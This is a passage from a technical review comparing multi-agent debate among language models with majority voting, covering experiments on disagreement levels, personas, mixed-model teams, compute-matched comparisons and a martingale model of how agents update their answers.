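Researchers have seldom compared such design choices. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most use a fixed group in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer and a vote decides the final answer. According to the review, this became the standard by convention rather than through systematic comparison.

The level of disagreement is one of the few choices that researchers have varied in small steps. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) added a prompt line telling an agent to agree with the others a certain percentage of the time. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, they gave this line to the negative debater. Without it, GPT-3.5's final answers were less accurate than the first debater's opening answers, because the negative debater contradicted correct answers as well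 as wrong ones.

On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, more agreement improved accuracy by about 15% in Liang and colleagues' protocol and by about 5% in Du and colleagues' protocol. With a target of 90% agreement, Liang and colleagues' protocol went from worst to best among the methods that Smit and colleagues compared on the full set of medical questions. Some of this gain probably came from the opposing model no longer spoiling good answers. Smit and colleagues had picked the 90% setting using part of the same question set, which makes the final score look somewhat better than it would on new questions. The setting also worked for GPT-4, but not for the open model Mixtral 8x7B.

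On a 50-question version of Liang and colleagues' counter-intuitive arithmetic, the pattern was reversed, and strong disagreement helped. Smit and colleagues had turned each question into a choice between the right answer and the tempting wrong one, which would explain the result. If the first debater chooses the wrong answer, an opponent who must disagree has to choose the right one, even without understanding the problem. Forced disagreement stops helping once most first answers are right.

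The best level of disagreement thus depends on how often the first answer is wrong. A developer can estimate that error rate for a familiar type of question by testing the model on examples, but has no basis for choosing the level for a new type.

Yao and colleagues adjusted the debaters' temperament instead, with eight prompts ranging from a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", which seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers. They tried all combinations on questions with right answers. Teams of highly agreeable agents generally did worst, and the best teams often combined the two types. But the gains were small. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, in debates between Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B on MMLU-Pro.

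On CommonsenseQA, two debating copies of Qwen3-32B scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, depending on their temperaments, while a single copy without debate scored 85.5%. Even the best combination of temperaments did not make up for the accuracy lost to debate. Its score is also partly luck, because it was the best of dozens, so the benefit of adjusting temperaments is smaller than these scores suggest.

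These experiments all create disagreement by instructing agents to disagree. Disagreement looks more useful when it arises because agents reach different answers. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), teams of agents solved logic puzzles better when their initial answers differed moderately, but the accuracy of those answers was a stronger predictor of success. An instruction to disagree adds no knowledge and can create new problems. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that debaters who compete may mislead, while those who seek consensus may drop useful objections too soon.

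### Does arguing change the agents' positions?

Hostile debate might help by making the agents examine their answers more carefully, or it might only make their language harsher. Qian (2026) tested this in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* using 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. The debaters were three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or a mixed team of GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. They debated in groups of two or three.

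Each agent first chose one of the survey's answers and wrote a paragraph explaining its position. The agents then replied to one another for four or five turns. For each turn, Qian assigned a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile instruction to test every position for weaknesses, or no instruction about tone. With each reply, the agent also reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering, which answer it now chose and its current position, but the other agents saw only the reply.

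The tone had a large effect on stated agreement but the agents seldom changed their choice, as the results for groups of two show.

| Group | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Turns with a changed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Same family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Mixed team | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

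Even hostile agents rarely disagreed strongly. Across all debates, only 9 of 7,797 replies were labelled "strongly disagree". Copies of one model mostly moved from strong to qualified agreement, while mixed teams more often moved to qualified disagreement. The labels generally matched the text of the replies. When a separate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated the text without seeing the labels, it gave the same rating in 82 to 92% of cases.

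Agents chose the same option at the end of a debate as at the start in 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the group. Those that changed their choice mostly did so after conceding a point. In groups of two, agents that strongly agreed with a reply that had just contradicted them always changed their choice when the pair were copies of one model or models of one family, and 55% did in mixed pairs. Each figure for pairs comes from 20 turns or fewer, but together they suggest that an explicit concession is a much stronger sign of a changed choice than a softer tone is.

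Qian also looked for changes too small to alter an agent's choice. Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling are open models, so Qian could read the probabilities behind their answers. After an objection, the probability of an agent's existing choice changed by only about 3 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 1 point for Inkling. Qwen3.8-27B did rate its own earlier paragraph of reasons lower, giving it 6.74 on a scale from 1 to 7 after a neutral filler text and 5.81 after an objection from an agent with which it went on to disagree. Inkling's ratings hardly changed.

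In a final experiment, Qian secretly told one agent in a mixed pair to argue against the message it was answering. The other agent expressed qualified disagreement in 76.0% of its replies, up from 25.7%, but changed its choice only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4%.

The set-up encouraged this stability. The prompt told agents not to change their position merely because they had to report it, which is sensible but may discourage changes in general. Copies of the same model probably began with the same option on many questions, so neither had a reason to switch. Each tone had only one wording, and another hostile prompt might have had a different effect.

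### Questions with right answers

Qian did not measure whether debate improves answers, and opinion questions have no correct option to measure against. The results do show that stated disagreement is poor evidence of reconsideration. Agents may fill a transcript with objections without ever coming close to changing their answers, and this could happen in a debate about mathematics too. But the results do not show that agents hold factual or mathematical answers as firmly as they hold opinions. An objection to a calculation can point to a particular wrong step, such as the missing turn in the circle puzzle, whereas an opinion seldom fails at a single step.

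Answers change much more often in some experiments on questions with right answers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five GPT-4o agents 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro and examined 1,040 on which the agents disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing any other answer, the agents changed 37% of their answers. They changed 47% after seeing the others' choices and 51% after seeing the others' reasoning as well. Most of the changes therefore required no debate. An agent that improves its answer after reading a peer's, as ChatGPT did in the download problem, might have made the same correction without reading it.

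Agents that had kept their answer after reconsidering it switched to another agent's answer 29.3% of the time once they saw the others' choices. Slightly more of these 960 changes corrected a wrong answer (349) than replaced the right answer with a wrong one (295). The other 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

These rates can't be compared directly with Qian's, because Hao and colleagues looked only at questions the agents had already disagreed on, which are the ones a model is least certain about. Models also differ greatly in how often they change their answers. When asked to reconsider alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

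A group of models can become unanimous even when few individual verdicts change. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven different models judge whether pieces of code were correct. On the 291 pieces for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, one round of debate changed only 11.8% of individual verdicts. The share of unanimous decisions still rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, because a single dissenter among seven is enough to prevent unanimity. Accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a difference that chance could explain. When the models judged nearly the same set a second time without input from peers, unanimity rose about 80% as much as it did with debate.

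So agents that kept their opinions through hostile debates and agents that agreed on code after one round both gained little from the arguments. Qian suggests this is because agents with the same prompt and similar knowledge have little new information to exchange. In one of the few debates that did change an agent's choice, GPT-5.6 Terra had answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue", meaning that a sexual orientation needs no moral approval. Inkling pointed out that people would ordinarily read the survey question as asking whether same-sex relationships are acceptable, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable". The objection worked because it raised a reading of the question that Terra's first answer had not taken into account. Qian therefore recommends giving agents different information or tools instead of telling them to disagree more, but has not yet tested this.

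## Debate against voting at equal computation

Part of debate's gain over a single answer may come simply from having more tries at the question. If $p$ is the share of questions that a method answers correctly, a vote among independent answers splits that gain into two parts:

$$p_{\text{debate}} - p_{\text{single}} = (p_{\text{vote}} - p_{\text{single}}) + (p_{\text{debate}} - p_{\text{vote}}).$$

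The first bracket is the gain from repeated sampling. The second is the gain from reading and arguing, as long as the debate and the vote use the same amount of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined the tables of nine studies of debate and similar systems. The agents beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat a set of independent samples. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion may not hold for the whole literature.

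### Equal in answers, tokens or time

Two methods can use equal computation by one measure and very different amounts by another. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debate with voting at nine answers each. On average, debate generated 1.06 times as many tokens as voting and took 1.6 times as long. It used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because each debater also read the others' answers. Voting could have drawn about 30 samples with the same total number of tokens.

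Counting only generated tokens favours debate because it leaves out the tokens the models read. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) used this count to compare debate with voting on two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. Mirzaei drew 16 independent answers to each question and calculated the accuracy and average token count of votes among 1 to 16 of them. These results form a curve of accuracy against tokens, and debate is worthwhile only if its accuracy is above the curve. On GSM8K and competition mathematics, debate scored 2.3 to 5.6 points below it. With 150 questions per test, none of the four gaps was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

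Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, matched time instead, which they estimated from the arithmetic a chip must do and the data it must move. A model reads a prompt's tokens in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time. Their formulas imply that writing a token takes roughly twelve times as long as reading one on the hardware they assumed. If a debate and a vote each write 3,000 tokens, but the debate reads 9,000 and the vote reads 500, the debate uses 3.4 times as many tokens but only about 1.2 times as much estimated time. Matching total tokens therefore allows the vote many more samples than matching time does.

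Debate and voting can seldom be given exactly equal computation, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a one-sided comparison can be enough. If a vote does at least as well as a debate and uses no more computation, the debate has added nothing over voting. If the debate does better, the improvement can be attributed to the exchange only when the vote used at least as much computation.

### Doubts from 2023 to 2025

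Doubts about debate appeared within months of the first protocols. Smit and colleagues compared methods on seven sets of questions using GPT-3.5, with each method at its best settings. Du and colleagues' debate protocol beat self-consistency on two sets, tied on two and did worse on three. Smit and colleagues plotted accuracy against price and time but held neither fixed. Huang and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2024. According to Wunderlich and colleagues, Huang's team reran Du and colleagues' set-up on GSM8K and found that debate did no better than a vote among an equal number of answers.

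Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, tested whether a better prompt could replace debate. Across three tests of commonsense, mathematics and logic, a single GPT-3.5 agent averaged 67.4% and three debaters averaged 71.7%. With a worked example in the prompt, the single agent rose to 75.6% and the debaters to 73.9%. Two of the tests had just 100 questions, so the final gap of 1.7 points is weak evidence that the single agent was better. Still, adding the example helped the single agent at least as much as adding two debaters did, and it used far less computation.

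In the same year, a group led by another Wang limited every method to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens and reported that self-consistency often won. Mirzaei objects that the group used 100 questions per dataset and gave no error margins, so many of the differences could be due to noise.

Zhang and colleagues tested many more combinations of method, model and task in their 2025 paper *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count, debate systems beat self-consistency in 19% of the paper's comparisons and trailed it by 7.3 points on average. Zhang and colleagues did not report equal tokens or cost, so their results don't show how each method would have done with the other's budget.

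### Nine debated answers against nine voted ones

Ferreira and colleagues ran a much larger test in which debate and voting used the same number of answers. They tested 23 open-weight models from eleven developers, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds under Du and colleagues' protocol, and a majority vote among their last answers decided the final answer. They compared this with a vote among nine independent answers from the same model, with the same spread of temperatures. Each task had 100 questions, except for the biographies, which covered 40 computer scientists.

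| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (% right) | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K (% right) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU (% right) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (% right) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies (% of checkable claims) | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

On GSM8K, debate scored 3.3 points higher than a single answer. Repeated sampling accounted for 3.1 of those points and the exchange between models for the other 0.2. On CommonsenseQA, repeated sampling added 8.0 points, but the exchange lowered the score by 2.3. That loss was statistically significant, while the differences between debate and voting on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU were not.

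The 9-point gap on biographies is weaker evidence than it looks. A program can't take a vote among biographies, so Ferreira and colleagues pooled the claims from all nine independent biographies and had other models judge them, but they pooled only three biographies for debate. One bad draft does less damage among nine than among three, so the independent answers had an advantage unrelated to the debate itself.

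Debate corrected more mistakes than it introduced. Counting every agent on every question, agents changed a wrong answer to the right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. But extra independent answers raised accuracy at least as much as debate did. In 2025, Choi and colleagues had already given a mathematical reason to expect no gain from debate beyond that from voting.

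Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In a separate test, ten mixed teams averaged 84.6% when they only voted on their first answers, 87.2% after one exchange, and between 87.0% and 87.5% after two, three or four. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell after the first exchange. The main experiment therefore used a third of debate's computation on a round that probably added little. Comparing a two-round debate with a vote among six answers would have been a fairer test of debate at its most efficient, though a vote among six may be nearly as accurate as a vote among nine.

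Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because frontier models score close to the ceiling on such benchmarks, which leaves debate little to improve. Small models also made it affordable to run more than 5,500 debates and controls. The first reason is sound for GSM8K, where most of the 23 models already scored above 90% alone. But the choice leaves open whether debate helps a frontier model on problems it still gets wrong.

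### Two faults that changed the result

In Ferreira and colleagues' original runs, debate scored 1.84 points lower than voting, almost entirely because of a fault in the set-up. Five models that write very long chains of reasoning had context windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. By the last round, the transcript could fill the window and leave no room for an answer, and the scoring program counted the blank as wrong. When Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected debates with a window of 131,000 tokens, the deficit shrank to 0.06 points.

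Another fault had favoured debate on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The software limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking instead of 40,960. Many independent answers broke off halfway through a derivation, but debaters in later rounds could finish quickly by building on what the others had written. Debate led by 3.2 points under this limit, but the difference was not significant. With the full allowance, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

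Even after that correction, debate typically generated only 0.6 times as many tokens as the vote on GPQA, because debaters who had read the others' answers stopped sooner. Someone who pays only for generated tokens might therefore prefer debate on GPQA. The saving looks much less attractive when prompt tokens are also counted, since third-round prompts could exceed 100,000 tokens.

A similar limit may still distort their results on MMLU-Pro, where voting beat debate by 2.0 points. Qwen3.5-9B scored 72% with one answer and 61% with a vote among nine. Voting can lower accuracy, but a drop this large suggests that something was cutting answers short.

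### Personas

Giving copies of a model different characters is an easy way to make them less alike. Du and colleagues had tried three professional roles and found no clear gain. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 much stranger personas, including a pirate captain and a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and selected teams by how differently each model represented the personas.

To measure this, they turned each description into a vector using the model's own internal values. They put the cosine similarities between the vectors into a matrix $S$ and computed its determinant. For two personas with similarity $s$, this is

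$$\det \begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2,$$

which is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are unrelated. For three personas, the determinant likewise approaches 0 when any of them are nearly identical.

The most varied trios scored 73.9% on CommonsenseQA, 4.4 points below debaters without personas. The most similar trios did even worse, at 7.3 points below, so variety doesn't explain the drop. The similar trios also scored 4.3 points lower than debaters without personas on GSM8K and 4.2 points lower on MMLU. Assigning any of these personas seems to have lowered accuracy, and three similar personas probably led the debaters to make the same mistakes.

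Stronger models tended to lose less accuracy. With Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in the study, the most varied persona team beat the vote by 87% to 83% on MMLU and 91% to 89% on CommonsenseQA. So the harm may not extend to frontier models. It also may not extend to ordinary professional roles, which Ferreira and colleagues used only in early trials.

### Mixed teams

Models from different developers should share fewer mistakes than copies of one model, so mixed teams are a more promising source of disagreement. Chen, Saha and Bansal built ReConcile on this idea in 2023. As Wang and colleagues describe it, different models hold a round-table discussion, state how confident they are, and then vote, with the more confident models' votes counting more. Zhang and colleagues had doubts about debate in general but also recommended mixing models. Ferreira and colleagues identify mixing as the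 explanation with the most consistent support in earlier work on debate.

A mixed team may beat each of its members because the discussion helps, or because the models have complementary knowledge, which a vote would also benefit from. Du and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because they compared their team of ChatGPT and Bard only with each model alone.

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting in 80 teams of three different models. For the votes, each model gave three independent answers. Debate scored 1.04 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.61, and 0.93 points lower on a second set of questions. When they gave more weight to the votes of models that were more accurate alone, the gap grew to 1.35 points.

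Mixing models still helped. On knowledge questions, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its own best member by at least 10 points in 19 cases. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting. Pooling the answers of several small models is therefore worthwhile, but there is little reason to have them debate first.

Debate beat voting for some kinds of team. It scored 0.44 points higher for teams of three strong models, and 2.8 points higher on MMLU for five-agent teams built from four models, with the weakest used twice. With so many comparisons, a few would favour debate by chance. The gain for strong teams is small, but it is a reason to repeat the test with better models. Ferreira and colleagues also did not try ReConcile's own protocol, in which stated confidence affects the result, so they have not ruled out that it helps.

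### The best case at an equal budget

Wunderlich and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for debate over a vote that uses similar computation. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and varied the numbers of samples, agents and rounds, using up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer. They also tested mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of the model answer, further copies each combine those answers into new ones, and a last copy writes the final answer. These copies see only the answers from the previous step, while debaters read a transcript that grows each round.

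| Method | Best setting | % right |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | One chain of thought | 64.3 |
| Vote | 10 samples | 68.7 |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4 |

Each score has an error margin of about three points, so debate's lead of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance. Wunderlich and colleagues argue that the pattern matters more than any one figure, because similar settings gave similar results. But they chose the best setting for each method using the same questions that produced the final scores. Debate had two numbers to vary and voting had only one, so there were more chances for a debate setting to score well by luck.

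The best method also depends on the computation budget. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting when the budget is at most three times the computation needed for a single answer. Voting levelled off at around 10 samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest budget they tried. Debate improved with more agents, up to four, but extra rounds did not reliably help. Using a better model mattered more than the choice of method or the amount of computation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 53% with every method, even when it used more computation than the 70B model needed for a single answer.

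Ferreira and colleagues' results conflict with these less than the headline results suggest. Both groups found that most of debate's value comes from one exchange among several agents, and neither found that debate among copies of one model was significantly better than voting. How computation was measured cannot explain the remaining difference, because matching time is slightly less favorable to debate than matching the number of answers, which ignores reading. Chance, the choice of settings and the model are likelier explanations.

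Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a stricter test on MMLU-Pro by matching total tokens. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds and wrote 15 answers, using about as many tokens as 22 independent samples. Debate scored 56.7%, about 1.5 points below a vote among independent samples. The 95% interval runs from 6.5 points behind to 3.5 ahead, so debate may still have a small advantage like the one Wunderlich and colleagues measured.

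The two studies disagree about mixture-of-agents. It trailed the vote by 7.2 points in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, but Wunderlich and colleagues found it efficient, including with the 8B model, so model size alone probably does not explain the difference. Other possible reasons are that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted input tokens in full and tested only a two-layer version.

Voting can also be improved. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, divided 128 answers from a small model into 16 groups. If a group's answers disagreed, their method transferred part of its vote to other groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 40.7% to 42.2% without generating another answer. The gain is about as large as the lead Wunderlich and colleagues reported for debate over an ordinary vote.

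### Questions about culture

Debate might be more useful when the agents know different things. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries. For each story, a model received a relevant social norm and had to say whether a character's behaviour followed it, broke it or did neither. Two different models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered, commented on each other's answers and then answered again. If they still disagreed, the larger Gemma-2 27B decided.

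Debate beat both single models in 20 of 21 pairings. In one pairing, Llama-3 scored 63.7% alone and Gemma-2 68.9%, while their debate reached 79.7%. Some of that gain comes from the judge, which scored 79.2% by itself. But Gemma-2's answers had risen to 76.7% before the judging step, compared with 72.5% when it reflected on its answers without Llama-3. In this pairing at least, the other model's comments seem to have helped.

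Debate looks better here than in Ferreira and colleagues' tests largely because of the choice of baseline. Each debate used six generations before any judging, while the baselines were one model answering once or reflecting on its own answer. Ki and colleagues did not compare debate with a vote among six answers from the two models, or with Gemma-2 27B choosing between the two first answers. The task may also matter, because at least one model in the pairing of Llama-3 and Gemma-2 was initially right on 82.6% of the stories, so the models had a lot of complementary knowledge. Without a vote among the same models, it is unclear how much discussion was needed to make use of that knowledge.

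### When each agent has only part of the evidence

Voting has a clearer weakness when each agent holds different facts and none has enough to answer alone. By sharing their facts, the agents can in principle reach an answer that they would not reach by voting separately, however many votes they cast.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a puzzle of this kind, in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. Every agent saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate but only two of the six that favoured the right one. The agents chose correctly in 18.2% of cases after a debate. A vote among 30 separate answers, using nearly the same number of tokens, was right in only 1.0%, because adding votes from misled agents made the wrong candidate more likely to win.

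Even so, the debaters did worse than random guessing (25% correct) and worse than agents that received irrelevant messages from other puzzles (24.8%). They seldom shared what they knew, and all five debaters mentioned all their private criteria in only 6% of cases. A debate of this kind makes sense only if something prevents one agent from seeing all the evidence. When a single copy of the model received all ten criteria, it chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate.

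## Why exchanging answers may leave average accuracy unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for why debate so rarely beats voting. In their model, agents tally one another's answers as evidence. On average, this leaves each agent just as likely to be right as before, so any gain has to come from the vote.

### Beliefs as counts

In the model, an agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each of the $K$ possible answers, which work like counts of past evidence. If answer 1 is the right one and $a_k$ is the agent's current count for answer $k$, its belief in the right answer is that answer's share of the total:

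$$p = \frac{a_1}{a_1 + a_2 + \cdots + a_K}.$$

To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random probabilities that add up to 1, and then uses them to draw an answer. This process represents the randomness of sampling from a language model. Averaged over both draws, the probability of each answer equals its share of the counts, so $p$ is also the probability that the agent's next answer is right.

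In each round, the agent reads its own and its neighbours' latest answers and adds 1 to the matching count for each. This update does not depend on the reasons behind an answer or on whether the answer is right.

Belief in the right answer is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example. It rises and falls, but the gambler never has grounds to expect a rise. To see why belief behaves this way, let $S$ be the sum of the agent's counts, $p$ its belief in the right answer and $n$ the number of answers it reads. If the agents it reads also have an average belief of $p$, it can expect $np$ right answers. The right answer's count is now $pS$, so the expected belief after the round is

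$$\frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p.$$

The condition on average belief holds when identical agents all read one another, because they start with the same counts and add the same answers. It can fail when agents read only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, where each reads only itself and its two neighbors. If each starts with counts of (1, 1) and only one answers correctly, the agent opposite it ends the round with a belief of 0.2 in the correct answer. The three agents it reads, including itself, average 0.33, so its belief should rise in the next round.

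### Five agents and two options

Suppose five identical agents choose between two options and each has counts of (3, 2), so each is right with probability 0.6. If they vote at once, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{5-k} = 0.683.$$

Now suppose the agents all read the five answers before answering again. If $X$ of the answers were right, each agent's belief becomes $(3 + X)/10$. On average $X$ is 3, so the expected belief is still 0.6, but the actual belief may be anything from 0.3 to 0.8.

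| Right answers in the first round | Probability | New belief | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 94.2% |

Overall, the second vote is right with probability 0.667, slightly less than the first. No agent has become less accurate on average, but the agents are no longer independent, because the chance results of the first round affect all of them. An unlucky first round that lowers belief in the right answer from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the vote's chance of being right by 18 points, while a lucky one that raises belief to 0.7 adds only 15.

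The debate also used ten answers. A vote among ten independent answers, with a coin toss to break ties, would be right with probability 0.733.

### Voting magnifies the likeliest answer

Choi and colleagues also proved a theorem about voting without debate. It assumes that the right answer is the likeliest one. Let $\Delta$ be its lead in probability over the next likeliest answer. If the number of agents $N$ is greater than $K/\Delta^2$, then

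$$P(\text{vote is right}) \geq 1 - e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\, -\, 1\right)^2}.$$

As $N$ grows, this bound approaches 1, even if each agent is right much less than half the time. But the bound is very loose for small groups. In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.2 and $K$ is 2, so the theorem applies only to groups of more than 50 agents. With 200 agents, the theorem guarantees a success rate of 63%, although the true rate is above 99%.

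Voting improves accuracy only if the correct answer is the most likely one, as assumed here. If the counts are (2, 3) instead, each agent is right 40% of the time, and adding voters lowers accuracy to 31.7% with five agents and 26.7% with nine.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that taking a vote among 64 samples, rather than using a single sample, lowered small models' expected accuracy on most of a set of hard science problems. Neither the agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its next token could identify those problems in advance. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that voting helped on easy questions but made no difference or lowered accuracy on hard ones.

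In the reversed example, with counts of (2, 3), one shared round raises the vote's chance of being right from 31.7% to 33.3%. A majority vote amplifies the agents' tendency less when their answers are less independent, and here they tend to be wrong. The martingale result does not rule out this gain, because it is about each agent's belief and not about the vote that follows a debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the result when it says that Choi and colleagues proved debate cannot beat a majority vote in expectation.

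### The experiments

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks, each with 100 to 300 questions. Two of these are HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and HH-RLHF, where they choose which of two responses is more helpful or less harmful. In the debates below, every agent read all the others' answers over two rounds, and a vote decided the final answer.

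| Test (% right) | One agent | Debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 |
| Average | 72.0 | 73.8 | 76.9 |

The vote used fewer answers and still scored higher on average. (A second table in the paper gives debate a lower score on formal logic, which makes its average 73.3%.) But the vote's whole lead came from arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five tests, debate tied or did better, by 1.3 points on average, though these differences are small for tests of this size. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote won five of the seven tests and averaged 72.4%, compared with 69.3% for debate. After one round of debate, three GPT-4 agents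 scored within about a point of the vote on four tests.

Voting's lead over debate on GSM8K also depends on how a program extracts the answers. Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, and voting scored 94.0% to debate's 88.7%. When they used Du and colleagues' extraction method instead, voting fell to 67.0% and debate to 75.3%, which put debate ahead.

To test the martingale itself, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and described the results as essentially flat. Most were, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. A larger problem is that the average Qwen agent was right on 54.0% of arithmetic questions in round 1, although a single agent scored 81.4%. In the paper's notation, agents give their independent answers in round 0. If round 1 follows the first exchange, the reported results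 leave out a fall of 27 points. If it doesn't, the paper's two measurements of an agent working alone differ by that much.

A more direct test supports the theory better. Choi and colleagues ran the next round of a formal logic debate five times from the same starting point and compared the average accuracy afterward with the accuracy before the round. Across six comparisons, accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points, although five of the six changes were increases.

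They then altered the debate so that right answers would be more likely to survive. In an "oracle" version, which needs the answer key, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for good. After five rounds this version averaged 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate. Two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the key. "Conformist" agents kept their answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and "follower" agents adopted the majority answer with 30% probability. These averaged 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9% for voting without debate. Both rules mainly preserve the result of the first vote, so it isn't surprising that neither improved on it.

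### Do agents only count answers?

The counting premise does not accurately describe how language models respond to one another. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) showed agents different parts of their peers' messages and measured the odds that an agent would choose a disagreeing peer's answer over its own. With Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only the peers' final answers multiplied these odds by about 1.8, while seeing only their reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. The reasoning may have mentioned the answer too, so the two effects are not completely separate. Labelling a peer's message as the agent's own earlier opinion, without changing the text, roughly doubled the odds that the agent would choose the answer in that message.

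Each additional right answer also has a different effect on accuracy. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o agents the answers of four constructed peers and varied how many of those answers were right. Accuracy was 5.6% with no right answers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Under Choi and colleagues' rule, each additional right answer would raise accuracy by the same amount.

Agents that respond this way favour the majority more strongly than the counting model predicts. Where the majority is usually right, reading its answers will raise an agent's average accuracy, but a vote would have produced much of that gain anyway. Hao and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On questions where the agents had disagreed, individual accuracy was 42.2% when they reconsidered alone and 45.9% when they read the others' reasoning, but over all 4,900 questions a vote scored 77.35% in both conditions.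 Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the others' reasoning corrected 107 group answers and made 107 correct ones wrong. So the martingale can fail for individual agents while Choi and colleagues' practical conclusion still holds.

The counting model also applies only when there is a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative tasks have no such list, so the proof does not rule out that debate improves them. Choi and colleagues found little change when agents debated summaries of news articles, but they tested only 30 articles and scored the summaries by their overlap with reference texts.

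### Do right answers persuade more often?

Average accuracy stays constant only if corrective and harmful flips are equally common, and often they aren't. Corrective flips were nearly twice as common as harmful ones in Ferreira and colleagues' tests, whereas *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found more harmful flips and declining accuracy over the rounds. These counts aren't enough to tell whether agents recognise better arguments, because right answers may simply have had more supporters.

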